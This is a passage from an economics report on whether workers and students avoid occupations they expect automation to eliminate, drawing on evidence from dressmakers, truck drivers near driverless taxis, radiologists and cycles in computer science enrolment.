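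### Dressmakers and milliners

The 2023 version of the study by Cavounidis and colleagues also covers dressmakers and milliners (hat makers), who made up about 8 per cent of employed American women in 1900. Most women's dresses and hats were made to measure in small shops, nearly all owned by women, and customers paid for skill in cutting cloth to fit a particular person. In 1913 an expert milliner earned $10 to $12 a week and a hat designer $40 to $75, while a teamster earned $10 to $17. Paper patterns had made it easier to sew at home, and department stores were beginning to sell ready-made clothes.

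The number of dressmakers and milliners rose slightly between 1900 and 1910, from 409,403 to 434,791, then fell to 234,790 in 1920 and 149,172 in 1930. Young women were already turning away from these trades before total employment in them fell. The share of employed 25-year-old women who worked in them dropped from 8.6 per cent in 1900 to 5.0 per cent in 1910, while the share among employed women over 55 fell only from 5.3 to 4.8 per cent.

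This shows that an occupation can lose its appeal to the young while its total numbers are still growing. It is less clear that fear of ready-made clothes was the reason. The number of employed women in the census rose from 5.0 to 8.3 million in the same decade, so young women may have found other work they preferred. Ready-made clothing was also expanding noticeably by the early 1900s, and some dressmakers may already have been losing customers. Consistent pay figures would help separate these explanations, but none exist. The individual records from the 1890 census are also missing, so entry and exit at each age could not be compared with an earlier decade, as they were for teamsters.

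### Jobs at risk from computers

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers would take over each of 702 occupations by about 2030. Their best-known conclusion was that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk. Cavounidis and colleagues used the estimates to look for signs of dread across many occupations.

The main difficulty was excluding occupations that computers had already damaged. From the 301 largest occupations, the researchers kept those that had gained workers between 2005 and 2013, then dropped any that lost more than about 18 per cent of their workers between 2013 and 2019, which left 152. They used these to estimate the difference between occupations with risk ratings of 0 and 100 per cent. Between 2005 and 2019, employment grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly in the riskiest occupations than in the safest, but weekly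 pay grew about 0.2 points a year faster. After the ratings came out in 2013, the difference in pay growth was about 0.7 points a year. The workforce also aged faster in the riskier occupations, partly because the people who joined them were older.

Because pay grew faster in the risky occupations, Cavounidis and colleagues conclude that workers were staying away, not that employers wanted fewer of them. But average pay could have risen partly because the mix of workers changed. Michael Böhm and co-authors (2024) found that people who stay in declining industries are better workers than those who leave, so average pay can rise even if nobody gets a raise. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore also followed people who were in the same occupation a year later, and found that their pay too had grown faster where the risk was higher. The difference was about 0.25 points a year for the whole period.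 For 2013 to 2019 alone, it was similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

*Automation risk and occupational choice* (Gonzalo Castex, Emma Chow and Evgenia Dechter, 2024) also uses the Frey and Osborne ratings, and examines which workers leave a threatened occupation. Its model has three periods and two jobs. In the second period, workers learn that one of the jobs may suffer a shock in the third, and their response depends on their ability. The model covers only workers' decisions, whereas Cavounidis and colleagues also let pay adjust and focus on age. Ability matters for interpreting pay because average pay changes with who leaves. The most able may leave first because they have the best alternatives, which would lower average pay and could hide an obsolescence rent. If the least able leave first because they expect to lose their jobs first, average pay would rise and the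 rent would look larger than it is.

*Behind the headline number*, a review of Frey and Osborne's method, criticises how subjectively they classified some occupations as fully automatable. Their risk ratings do have some predictive value, since among occupations that had been growing until 2013, those with higher ratings grew more slowly or shrank over the next six years. But the ratings are experts' estimates, and the employment data don't show whether cashiers or bookkeepers had heard of them or agreed with them.

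Frey and Osborne also rated many low-paid jobs as being at high risk of automation. Low-paid Americans got unusually large raises in the late 2010s, when unemployment was low and many states increased their minimum wages. Those raises could account for some of the faster pay growth after 2013, and the researchers' adjustments for age, education and other characteristics do not rule this out.

### Other reasons for high pay and falling numbers

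Automation that has already happened can also raise pay while employment falls. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that the effect depends on which tasks are automated. Automating the easy tasks leaves work that requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do earn more. If the difficult tasks are automated instead, more people can do the job and pay falls. An accounting firm that automates data entry might end up with fewer and better-paid accountants even if nobody is worried about the occupation's future.

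A job that has become harder to qualify for could also have an older workforce, because experience takes time to acquire. But this does not clearly explain why older people would move into the job from other occupations, since they, like young entrants, would lack the expertise. The older men who became teamsters in the 1910s are therefore hard to explain this way, and they remain the best historical evidence for the model.

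Pay can also rise in an exposed occupation without job losses or fear about its future, because the technology makes its workers more productive. *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation* (2024) reports that German pay grew faster between 2012 and 2019 in occupations that were more susceptible to AI. The study found almost no sign that this was because the weakest workers had lost their jobs. Susceptible workers were less than 0.01 percentage points more likely to end up in marginal jobs or out of work. That measure leaves out moves to other full-time jobs, so it cannot show whether worried workers were changing occupation.

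An ageing workforce is, by itself, weak evidence that people expected an occupation to disappear. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2022) studied what happened to American telephone operators when AT&T replaced them with mechanical switches. In 1910, 80 per cent of female operators in the telephone industry were aged 16 to 25, and by 1940 only 30 per cent were. This change was much larger than the one among teamsters in the 1910s, but it happened while the machines were taking over the work. Young women may have stayed away because they foresaw the end of the job or because the company had stopped hiring. Feigenbaum and Gross also put everyone aged 26 or over in one group, so we cannot tell from their figures whether women close to retirement behaved differently from women of 30. Their evidence is mostly about how people adjust once a machine has arrived. Testing for dread among telephone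 operators would require pay and hiring records from cities where the switches were expected but not yet installed.

### What high pay tells a newcomer

Pay can rise in an occupation while career earnings fall, although people usually take rising pay as a sign that the occupation is doing well. In the example above, a school leaver who looked only at pay would see the 18 per cent rise and miss the 6 per cent fall in average career earnings. If the number of workers is falling and the new recruits are mostly in their fifties, the pay probably includes some compensation for the expectation that the occupation won't last long.

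An obsolescence rent depends on people's fears, which may be mistaken. If the machine never came, everyone who had joined the trade in the example would keep earning an extra $9,000 a year. A young person with good reason to think that others exaggerate the danger could therefore benefit from joining.

Asking people who already do the job is not a reliable way to find out how large people in general think the threat is. As Cavounidis and colleagues point out when they discuss today's truck drivers, those who join a threatened occupation tend to be the ones who think the threat is small. Employers may also respond to higher pay by automating the job sooner, which the model leaves out because it treats the risk of automation as fixed.

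The extra pay also depends on workers having safer jobs to move to. In the model, all other jobs are free of risk. If people expected transformative AI to threaten most occupations equally, employers would not have to pay extra to fill any one of them, and an accountant's pay might stay level with everyone else's even if most people expected accounting to disappear.

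## Truck drivers and radiologists: two forecasts that ran ahead of the machines

In 2016 and 2017, American truck drivers and radiologists (the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans) heard that machines would soon do their work. Nearly ten years later, employers still hire for both jobs. Any change in who trained for them is therefore easier to attribute to a forecast than it was for the teamsters, because motor trucks were already common by the 1920 census and could have caused the change themselves.

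By 2017 more than 30 companies were working on driverless vehicles. The most optimistic expected them to be in regular use within three to five years, according to the Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift* (2017). RAND's *What Autonomous Vehicles Could Mean for American Workers* (2017) warned that the jobs of nearly 4 million professional drivers could become obsolete, depending partly on how much of their work was driving. The Eno Center for Transportation (2017) thought it was too early for alarm, since long-haul trucking was short of workers and automation might let drivers rest on the road. Someone choosing a job that year could hear that drivers would soon be unnecessary, even while trucking firms needed more of them.

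The optimistic dates for self-driving trucks passed, and Cavounidis and colleagues remarked in 2024 that the trucks seemed to have been "five years away" for a decade. The official count of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2016 to almost 2 million in 2022. If fear of automation kept people out of trucking, it slowed the occupation's growth but didn't stop it, so evidence of that effect has to come from comparing places or age groups.

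### Commercial licences near driverless taxis

Salman compared places using the spread of Waymo, the first company to offer the public rides in driverless taxis. Salman mapped 136 zip codes (American postal areas) that Waymo served between 2017 and 2024. The service began in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2017, reached San Francisco in 2021 and downtown Phoenix in 2022, and had spread to Los Angeles and Austin by 2024. A truck driver who sees driverless taxis in traffic may conclude that trucks will be next.

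Salman had yearly counts of active licences in California from 2012 to 2025. About 550,000 of the state's 28 million licences in 2024 were Class A commercial licences, which drivers need for tractor-trailers. After Waymo arrived in a zip code, the Class A share of licences fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage point relative to other zip codes in the same county. The shares had moved in parallel before Waymo arrived. Among zip codes with Waymo, those with more trips between 2022 and 2024 had fewer commercial licence holders in 2025.

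The average Class A share in California is 2.8 per cent, so this is a fall of between a fifth and a third of that. The fall is surprisingly large, because most of these people already held a licence and could keep it at little cost while they waited to see what happened. Waymo chooses where to operate, and Salman (2026) acknowledges in *Essays in Household Finance* that it may enter areas where residents' incomes are changing. A neighbourhood that is getting richer might attract a taxi company and lose truck drivers to higher rents, even if none of them worried about automation.

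### News from friends in other cities

Studying New York State avoids much of this problem because Waymo did not serve the public there in those years. New Yorkers could still hear about the taxis from friends in Phoenix or San Francisco. Salman measured this exposure with a Facebook index of how likely users in any two places are to be friends. A zip code's exposure is the share of its total connectedness that goes to places with driverless taxis, so it rises when Waymo opens somewhere residents have friends. In 2021 it rose most on Long Island and in Ithaca, and in 2022 Syracuse and Albany became new hot spots.

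The licence data cover 211,147 Class A licences issued between 2015 and 2023. Salman compared zip codes within the same county, so a county-wide slump in haulage would not affect the result. The table gives the estimated change in the share of commercial drivers when exposure is one standard deviation higher. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from Salman's standard errors.

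| Group | Change, percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Class A licences | −0.23 | −0.40 to −0.06 |
| New York, Class A, aged 42 or under | −0.41 | −0.78 to −0.04 |
| New York, Class B licences | +0.03 | −0.02 to +0.08 |
| United States, employment in truck driving (to 2021) | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.01 |

The fall of 0.23 percentage points is about 9 per cent of the average Class A share in New York. The New York data count licences issued each year, so they reflect people's current decisions more closely than the Californian data, which count everyone who holds a licence, but they do not distinguish new drivers from those renewing.

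The estimate for younger people is almost twice as large, but its range is so wide that the true effect on them might not be any larger than the effect on everyone. Salman also points out that young people see more about driverless cars online, so they may have seen more news rather than reacted more strongly to the same news.

Class B licences cover buses and smaller trucks, and their holders mostly work locally. They spend more of their time loading, inspecting the vehicle and dealing with customers, tasks that driverless technology does not do. Salman found no clear effect on Class B licences after adding the full set of controls. If New Yorkers with friends in San Francisco had lost interest in driving jobs in general, these licences should have fallen too.

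The friends might also have passed on other news, for example about AI or the economy. In placebo tests, Salman therefore matched each zip code that had driverless taxis with a similar one elsewhere that had none, and measured New Yorkers' friendships with people in the matched places. These friendships had no statistically significant effect on licences, which suggests that news about the taxis themselves mattered.

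The timing is harder to interpret. Licences fell more sharply after Waymo opened in San Francisco in 2021 than after it opened in the Phoenix suburbs in 2017. Salman attributes this to New York's closer ties with San Francisco, which would spread the news faster. But the pandemic was also disrupting trucking in 2021. The more exposed zip codes had more graduates (15 per cent of residents, against 12) and higher earnings, so they may have recovered differently. Salman lets the effects of education and earnings vary from year to year, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

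### From New York to 180,000 drivers

In the November 2025 version of the study, Salman applies the 9 per cent to the roughly 2 million heavy-truck drivers in the United States. On that basis, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure would reduce their number by about 180,000.

The 9 per cent figure needs caution because it measures the fall in licences issued, not in drivers. New York licences last eight years, so if an eighth come up for renewal each year, issuing 9 per cent fewer would reduce the number of holders by only about 1 per cent in the first year. Some holders also do not drive for a living.

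Salman's own national estimate, based on a large yearly government survey called the American Community Survey, is much smaller. It is a fall in truck-driving employment of 1.2 per cent of the average level, which would be about 24,000 people out of 2 million drivers. This may be too low, because the survey data end in 2021, soon after the San Francisco launch, and include some other delivery and sales drivers. The gap between 24,000 and 180,000 is still too wide for either figure to measure how many drivers the country has lost.

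A comparison between neighbouring places also cannot show what happens when the whole country hears the same forecast. If fewer people in exposed areas want to drive trucks, firms can raise pay and recruit elsewhere, which would make the national fall smaller. But newspaper and television reports reach everyone, so the comparison misses most of their effect. Salman thinks that effect may be the larger one. The 2026 dissertation repeats the 9 per cent estimate, but its introduction and New York licence results leave out the 180,000 figure.

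### Drivers who stayed

The simple stay-or-leave inequality omits other options for workers who expect to lose their occupation. They can save, borrow less or work longer hours while the pay lasts. In the national survey, drivers in areas one standard deviation more exposed worked about 12 minutes more a week and earned about 2.6 per cent more a year. Twelve minutes is less than half of 1 per cent of a 45-hour week, so most of the extra income came from higher hourly pay.

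That could be an obsolescence rent. Salman suggests that drivers may also have worked more to build up savings. However, both results come only from the launch in the Phoenix suburbs, which had the weaker effect on New York licences, and truckers have strong incentives to underreport their hours.

Drivers in more exposed areas were also slightly less likely to have a mortgage, though this result is only marginally significant. They may have been reluctant to take on fixed payments when unsure of their future income. Drivers who planned to buy a home may also have been the first to leave the job, which would make mortgages less common even if nobody who stayed had changed their plans.

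Shopping records give a more indirect sign of worry. Salman followed 2,365 households that scanned their groceries and other purchases and were headed by men in driving or related jobs. After the San Francisco launch, households in more exposed zip codes spent $2.60 a month more on alcohol and tobacco than those in less exposed ones, an increase of 15 per cent. Their total spending did not change significantly, and no other occupational group significantly increased its spending on alcohol and tobacco.

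Salman takes this as a sign of anxiety about automation, because other research links drinking and smoking to anxiety. But only about half the people in this occupational category drive vehicles, and many of the others work in factories. The households were not asked whether they had heard of driverless taxis or feared for their jobs, so the link to automation remains a guess.

### Older recruits and uncertain totals

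Cavounidis and colleagues looked at age instead of place. They compared the rates at which men entered and stayed in truck driving in 2015–2018 with those in 2005–2006, and did the same for nearby occupations at low risk from computers, such as cooks, farm managers and construction managers.

Among men aged 30 to 45, entry into trucking fell much more than entry into the other occupations. It rose among older men, except those close to retirement. Drivers aged 46 to 56 also became more likely to stay, as the researchers' model predicts.

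Among men aged 30 or under, entry into trucking fell only slightly more than entry into the comparison occupations, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is unexpected because the youngest men have the most working years to lose, so a forecast that deterred 35-year-olds should have deterred 25-year-olds at least as much. Perhaps younger men expected to leave trucking within a few years anyway, or something other than automation discouraged men with families from long-haul work.

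The researchers are more doubtful about total employment and pay. They call the evidence "very mixed", because the results depend on who counts as a trucker, which occupations truckers are compared with and which survey is used. Their preferred survey showed weak signs that fear of automation was already reducing employment, but they chose not to publish those results in case readers made too much of them.

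Industry figures are inconclusive. Emerging Europe's *The long haul* reports that the American Trucking Associations, a trade group, puts the median driver's age at 57 and the shortage at 82,000 drivers in 2026. In Salman's data, the median age is 48 among New York's Class A licence holders and 49 among drivers nationally. The trade group may be counting a narrower set of drivers, but its figure would be poor evidence that the workforce has aged by nearly a decade.

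The shortage is also disputed. Emerging Europe reports that FreightWaves, a freight-news site, called it a myth in 2025 because 35,000 trucking firms had closed in 2023 for lack of loads. Automotive Logistics' *Moving money, not metal* describes a shortage that returned in 2026 and attributes it to regulation, an ageing workforce and hauliers' rates. Any of these could make it harder to recruit young drivers, whatever they think about automation.

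### Driverless trucks in late 2026

Driverless trucks now carry freight, though in very small numbers. *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (Transport Topics, 2025) reports that Aurora, one of the leading developers, had five running in autumn 2025. By June 2026 its trucks had driven 440,000 miles, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). A long-haul driver covers around 100,000 miles a year, so that is between four and five years of one person's work.

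The companies plan to grow quickly. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) set a target of more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that the carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 trucks equipped with Aurora's system, and that the manufacturer Roush aims to build them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that Kodiak, a rival developer, had completed 93 per cent of the safety case for its driverless long-haul service in September and still planned to launch by the end of the year.

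California, where Salman found the largest effect, issued its first permits to test autonomous trucks only in August 2026. Days earlier, the Teamsters union had sued to repeal the rules that allow such permits, according to Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

Even if Aurora meets its target, it will have about one driverless truck for every 10,000 heavy-truck drivers. The people in Salman's data who gave up trucking because of automation were therefore acting on a forecast. If production reaches thousands of trucks a year, researchers will later find it harder to tell whether people are responding to automation they expect or automation that has already happened, at least on the main routes in Texas and the rest of the southern United States.

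### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, told a Toronto conference in 2016, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Hinton was predicting how well machines would read images, and early results supported him. In 2017 researchers at Stanford reported that their program CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than practising radiologists. But radiologists also discuss cases with other doctors, supervise scans, carry out procedures and teach. Deena Mousa's 2025 article *The algorithm will see you now* cites research which found that radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that work,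 each radiologist could handle about 56 per cent more cases, and hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if demand grew by less than that.

So far, demand for radiologists has been strong. Mousa puts their average income in the United States at $520,000 in 2025, which made radiology the second-best-paid medical specialty. That was 48 per cent more than in 2015, or around 9 per cent more after inflation. Vacancy rates were at a record high. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated in its 2024 census that the health service had 29 per cent fewer radiologists than it needed.

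Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together, and radiologists to become much more efficient.

Hospitals already use AI in this way. The *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 250 AI models, including one that outlines kidneys on scans and saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes each time. The clinic also employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. In 2023, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported on a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 80,000 women, in which AI chose whether one or two radiologists read each scan. This reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent without reducing the number of cancers found. Savings on that scale could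 eventually lower demand for radiologists, but hospitals that are short of staff may first use the time to clear their backlogs.

### Reluctant students and full training programmes

Surveys soon after Hinton's remark suggested that medical students had taken such warnings seriously. *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology*, by Cherry Sit and colleagues (2020), covered 484 students at 19 British medical schools, of whom 49 per cent said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. In an American survey of 156 students, which Chan Park, Paul Yi and Eliot Siegel published in 2021, 44 per cent said AI had made them less enthusiastic about radiology.

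These percentages include students who would never have become radiologists. A Canadian survey by Bo Gong and colleagues, published in 2019, gives a better idea of how many potential recruits radiology lost. Of its 322 respondents, 29 per cent thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, and 68 per cent thought it would reduce demand for them. Among those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice, about one in six said anxiety about AI had ruled it out.

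Losing one potential recruit in six would be a larger response than the 9 per cent fall Salman estimates for commercial licences in New York. But it did not lead to fewer trainees in the United States. American medical graduates apply for specialist training through the Match, a national system that pairs them with hospital programmes. According to Mousa, radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 places in the 2025 Match, 4 per cent more than in 2024. They have filled nearly all their places in recent years.

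A limit on training places can explain how both findings are true. Suppose 1,500 students want 1,200 places. If one in six decides against radiology because of AI, 1,250 remain and the programmes still fill every place. Some students who would otherwise have been turned down get in. Programmes might end up with weaker applicants, but the number of new radiologists would not change. In Britain, too, several times as many doctors apply to train in radiology as there are posts, so the number of posts determines the number of trainees.

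Some of the reluctance may also have been temporary. American students' interest in radiology fell in the early 2010s, when new radiologists struggled to find jobs, and recovered later in the decade even as warnings about AI spread. Students who told a researcher in 2018 that AI worried them could still have applied in 2020, after seeing hospitals compete for radiologists.

The rise in radiologists' pay is therefore poor evidence of an obsolescence rent. Such a rent would arise only if fear of automation reduced the supply of new radiologists, but the number of training places grew. Growing demand for scans is a simpler explanation.

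### Why the two occupations responded differently

No comparable national cap limits the number of new truck drivers. Anyone who qualifies can get a licence, so each person who decides against getting one reduces the number issued. The lack of a cap alone could explain much of the difference between New York's licence records and the Match.

Because truck drivers train for much less time than radiologists, fear of obsolescence should have mattered less to them. A person can train for a commercial licence in weeks, and a few good years of pay would easily cover the cost. American radiologists spend four years at medical school and at least five more in training. In the model by Cavounidis and colleagues, fear of obsolescence should matter less in an occupation that people can quickly join and leave. That is another reason to be wary of Salman's larger estimates, although drivers in their forties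 who cannot find similar pay elsewhere may not feel free to leave.

Most of a radiologist's training, however, does not commit them to radiology. Students choose a specialty near the end of medical school and can pick another without losing the years already spent, which may help explain why so many said they were put off radiology. Switching sets them back only after they have started specialist training.

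People entering the two occupations also hear about automation from different sources. In the Canadian survey, students interested in radiology valued the opinions of local radiologists, and those who had spent more time around radiology were less anxious about AI. Working radiologists can explain which parts of the job the software does, though they have an interest in attracting recruits. A New Yorker whose friend has ridden in a driverless taxi hears that the technology works, but probably learns nothing about loading docks, winter roads or the cost of a driverless truck.

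The taxis are also much easier to notice. Waymo completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to Hubbard (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In a survey described in UC San Diego's *Americans Don’t Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*, about 85 per cent of Americans expected widespread driverless vehicles to cost jobs in ride-hailing and delivery. Few people see software marking a possible tumour on a scan, and a student who visits a radiology department to see it will also see radiologists with more scans than they can read.

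## Why enrolments follow today's job market and overshoot

American medical students turned away from radiology when jobs were scarce, years before Hinton's warning about AI. Students who avoid computer science today may likewise be responding to recent graduates' difficulty finding work. Counts of first-year students would look the same whether students were reacting to the current job market or anticipating the effects of AI.

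### How a shortage leads to a glut

In the 1970s the economist Richard Freeman studied engineers and described a cobweb cycle, in which shortages and gluts alternate because students choose a field by its current wages but graduate years later. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) illustrates it with the founding of NASA in 1958. Employers wanted more engineers, but colleges needed four years to produce them, so pay jumped and employers complained of a shortage. Students enrolled as if the high pay would last. When they all graduated, pay fell and people began to talk of a glut. Enrolment then dropped, which led to the next shortage.

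Suppose this year's graduating class is 10 per cent smaller than the size at which the market would settle. Each 1 per cent shortfall in graduates raises starting pay by 0.4 per cent, and each 1 per cent of extra pay attracts 2 per cent more first-year students. A surplus has the opposite effects.

| Year | Graduates | Starting pay | First-year students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10% | +4% | +8% |
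| 4 | +8% | −3.2% | −6.4% |
| 8 | −6.4% | +2.6% | +5.1% |
| 12 | +5.1% | −2.0% | −4.1% |

Each swing is 0.8 times the size of the last because 0.4 times 2 is 0.8. The swings die out whenever this product is below 1, though at 0.8 they take 44 years to shrink below 1 per cent. If 3 per cent more students enrolled for each 1 per cent of extra pay, the product would be 1.2 and the swings would grow from −10 to +12, −14.4 and +17.3 per cent. The example assumes that the starting pay of each new class depends only on the size of that class. In practice, new graduates compete with experienced engineers for some jobs, which probably makes pay less sensitive to class size.

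The National Academy of Engineering expects the market to settle faster if students look ahead or if employers can find people who do not need years of training. Since 1990 the United States has offered more temporary visas to skilled workers, so employers can recruit engineers from abroad within about a year. That should shorten the cycles and reduce the changes in pay.

Freeman tested the idea with two main equations. In one, first-year engineering enrolment rises with engineers' starting salaries and falls with pay in other professions. In the other, starting salaries rise with research spending and factory output and fall with the number of new graduates. Together they imply that a large graduating class reduces the next intake. According to Syverson's *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market* (1988), the equations accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation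 between 1948 and 1967.

Syverson extended the model to 1986 and found that it still fit enrolment closely, while the number of 18-year-olds had no significant effect. But a good fit does not mean that each glut caused the next shortage. Research spending, about half of it federal, drove much of the demand for engineers, and enrolment fell in the early 1970s after the government cut its share. Syverson also points out that demand could grow fast enough to absorb every large class without a glut.

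### Whether students look ahead

A student who understood the cobweb cycle would enrol during a glut, when others were staying away, and graduate into a shortage. If enough students did this, the cycle would disappear.

Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, modelled students who compare the pay they expect over a career in engineering with their prospects elsewhere. In an earlier draft of the model, they tested several assumptions about how students form these expectations, according to the National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000). In one version students looked only at current pay, as in the cobweb model, and in others they used past pay, estimated future pay or both. Ryoo and Rosen concluded that students look ahead, so enrolment should swing less than the cobweb model predicts.

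The two theories differ most clearly on how students already at engineering school affect new enrolments. Those students do not yet affect pay, so a newcomer who looks only at current pay will ignore them, while one who looks ahead will see them as future competitors. Newcomers in Ryoo and Rosen's model look ahead, so a large number of students already enrolled deters new ones.

Their published conclusion is only that a model in which students use "some forward-looking elements" fits the data reasonably well, which is consistent with many students never thinking about future demand. Economists at the National Research Council's workshop also noted that turning points are much harder to forecast than long trends, and appear in the data only years after they happen. A student who correctly allows for the number of people in the year above may still have no idea when AI will reduce demand for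 engineers.

Overshooting does not prove that students are short-sighted. *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions* (Majumdar and Shimmotsu, 2006) studies scientists and engineers in Canada. Its model shows overshooting even when students have rational expectations, meaning that they use all available information and make no systematic errors. After a single improvement in research funding, the number of science graduates rises, then falls below its long-run level and stays there for a long time.

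Students' choices of subject follow past pay quite closely. *Do completed college majors respond to changes in wages?* (Long, Goldhaber and Huntington-Klein, 2015) compared the subjects in which Americans graduated between 1982 and 2012 with pay in related occupations. The link was strongest with pay three years before graduation, when the graduates were in their first year. The cobweb model predicts this delay, but students who think carefully about the future could also produce it if they decide that current pay is the best guide available. Women, black and Hispanic students, and students with low test scores were less likely to respond to changes in pay.

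Students' response to pay has varied over time. Bound and Morales (2018), in *Workforce Trends in Computer Science*, report that computer scientists' median pay rose by 14.1 per cent relative to other graduates' between 1995 and 2000, while computer science's share of degrees rose by 44 per cent. Between 2008 and 2013, relative pay rose by 7.6 per cent and the share of degrees by 12.5 per cent. The share therefore rose by about 3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in relative pay in the first period, and by about 1.6 per cent in the second. The later students may have doubted that the higher pay would last. Huntington-Klein and Ackert (2018), in *The Changing Importance of Earnings in College Major Choice*, found that the response to pay weakened across subjects between 1973 and 2013. If so, cobweb swings in enrolment should also have become smaller.

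### Computer science's first collapse

Computer science has had larger swings than the example above. NCES (2022), the American government's education statistics agency, gives these numbers of bachelor's degrees:

| Academic year | Degrees | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | 42,337 | |
| 1995–96 | 24,506 | −42% |
| 2003–04 | 59,488 | +143% |
| 2008–09 | 37,992 | −36% |
| 2020–21 | 104,874 | +176% |

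In a simple cobweb model with four-year degrees, peaks come eight years apart. These two peaks were 18 years apart, so the first boom and bust probably didn't cause the second.

Eric Roberts, who was running Wellesley College's computer science department when the first collapse began, argues that the two collapses had different causes. In *A History of Capacity Challenges in Computer Science* (Roberts, 2016), he attributes the first to a shortage of teachers. American and Canadian universities produced only 248 computer science PhDs in 1979, and fewer than 100 of those graduates chose academic careers, although more than 650 posts were open. From about 1984, most departments limited student numbers. *What happened during the downturn in the 1980s?*, another part of Roberts's history, reports that Berkeley admitted only students with perfect grades to its electrical engineering and computer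 science course.

On this account, students still wanted to study computer science, and the number of places determined the number of graduates, as it later did in radiology. But Bound and Morales also describe a boom and bust in computer workers' relative pay in the late 1970s and 1980s that was larger than the one around 2000. Some students may therefore have chosen other subjects because of pay while colleges turned others away. The National Academies' *Assessing and Responding to the Growth of Computer Science Undergraduate Enrollments* (2018) reports that its committee could not agree on how far economic conditions had caused past swings in enrolment.

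### The technology bust and the fear of offshoring

The second collapse is closer to the present case because people lost jobs and expected many more to disappear. Internet companies failed in large numbers after the stock market bubble burst, and employment in information technology dipped between 2000 and 2002. Many people also believed that American firms would soon move programming to lower-wage countries such as India (offshoring), and some expected computers to automate programming.

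Total computer science enrolment can keep rising for a while after newcomers lose interest, because it includes students who chose the subject during the boom. The number of newly declared majors responds sooner. It fell from 15,958 in autumn 2000 to 7,915 in autumn 2007, with most of the fall by about 2005, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Study shows low national computer science enrollment*. Total enrolment kept growing after the bubble burst, then fell by 19 per cent in 2003 amid widespread worry about offshoring, according to Schoenberger (2004), in *U.S. students shun computer sciences*. This delay may explain why early reports seem to show that offshoring mattered more than the bust.

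Roberts puts more weight on the slow recovery in enrolment. In *What happened during the downturn in the 2000s?*, he says the industry was hiring at its old rate by 2004, but student numbers did not rise substantially until after the mortgage crisis of 2007. Kessler (2004) reported in *Fewer college students choose computer majors* that enrolment was still falling in August 2004 as technology firms recovered. San Jose State University, in Silicon Valley, had 417 full-time computer science undergraduates that autumn, down from 525 a year before.

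The forecast of vanishing jobs was wrong for that period. The ACM, a society for computing professionals, reported in 2006 that the United States had more information technology jobs than at the height of the boom, despite a large increase in offshoring. Roberts thinks students stayed away because they believed the forecast. When one speaker told a conference that career opportunities were at an all-time high, online comments ran at least ten to one against her.

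But pay recovered later than hiring. Bound and Morales find that computer scientists' pay fell relative to other graduates' until 2006. Adding the three-year delay found by Long and colleagues gives 2009, when the number of degrees reached its low point. Pay alone could have led students to avoid computer science throughout those years, even if they had never heard of offshoring.

Differences between places also suggest that the bust itself mattered. Weinstein (2022), in *Local Labor Markets and Human Capital Investments*, found that the share of students taking related degrees changed more after the bust at universities in areas more exposed to it. National news about offshoring does not easily explain this difference, because it reached students everywhere. An earlier version of the study found that a lack of information about other areas did not explain it either. Students were more likely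 responding to local jobs because moving is difficult. Still, people in technology centres may have heard more about offshoring as well as seen more layoffs, and degrees also changed on average across the country.

The bust and the fall in pay can explain most of the timing of the decline. Fear of offshoring probably added to it, but these studies do not measure how much. Pay does not show this either, because an obsolescence rent would have appeared only once fewer graduates reached employers, and the number of graduates did not start to fall until 2004–05.

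### Graduates and employers after the bust

Many people who finished computer science degrees after the bust did not become computer scientists. Bound and Morales compare the number of computer science degrees in each year with the number of people from the same graduating year who were working in the field two to four years later. More people entered the field than had studied it during the late 1990s boom, but in the following decade the number entering was smaller than the number of degrees.

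In 2009–2014 demand was high again, but more than 40 per cent of computer science graduates still worked in other occupations. Those who became software developers earned nearly a fifth more than computer science graduates in jobs outside science and technology. Part of this difference may be because better programmers were more likely to get developer jobs.

Employers were complaining of shortages before student numbers recovered. In February 2007 Roberts told a scientific meeting that computing's biggest problem was a lack of qualified workers, according to *Computer science trouble lies in education, not jobs, professor says* (2007). But firms could hire graduates from other fields and workers from abroad without waiting for a new class to graduate. According to the National Academies, only 37 per cent of graduates aged 23 to 39 in computing jobs in 2009–2014 had a computing degree. The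 share of computer scientists who had moved to the United States after the age of 22 rose from 10.6 per cent in 1994 to 26.8 per cent in 2015.

This flexibility limits what a student can gain by choosing an unpopular subject. Someone who started computer science in 2005 had fewer classmates to compete with for jobs, but also competed with engineers, business graduates and programmers from abroad. They would have graduated in 2009, during a recession that no model of engineering enrolment would have predicted.

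### What students know about pay

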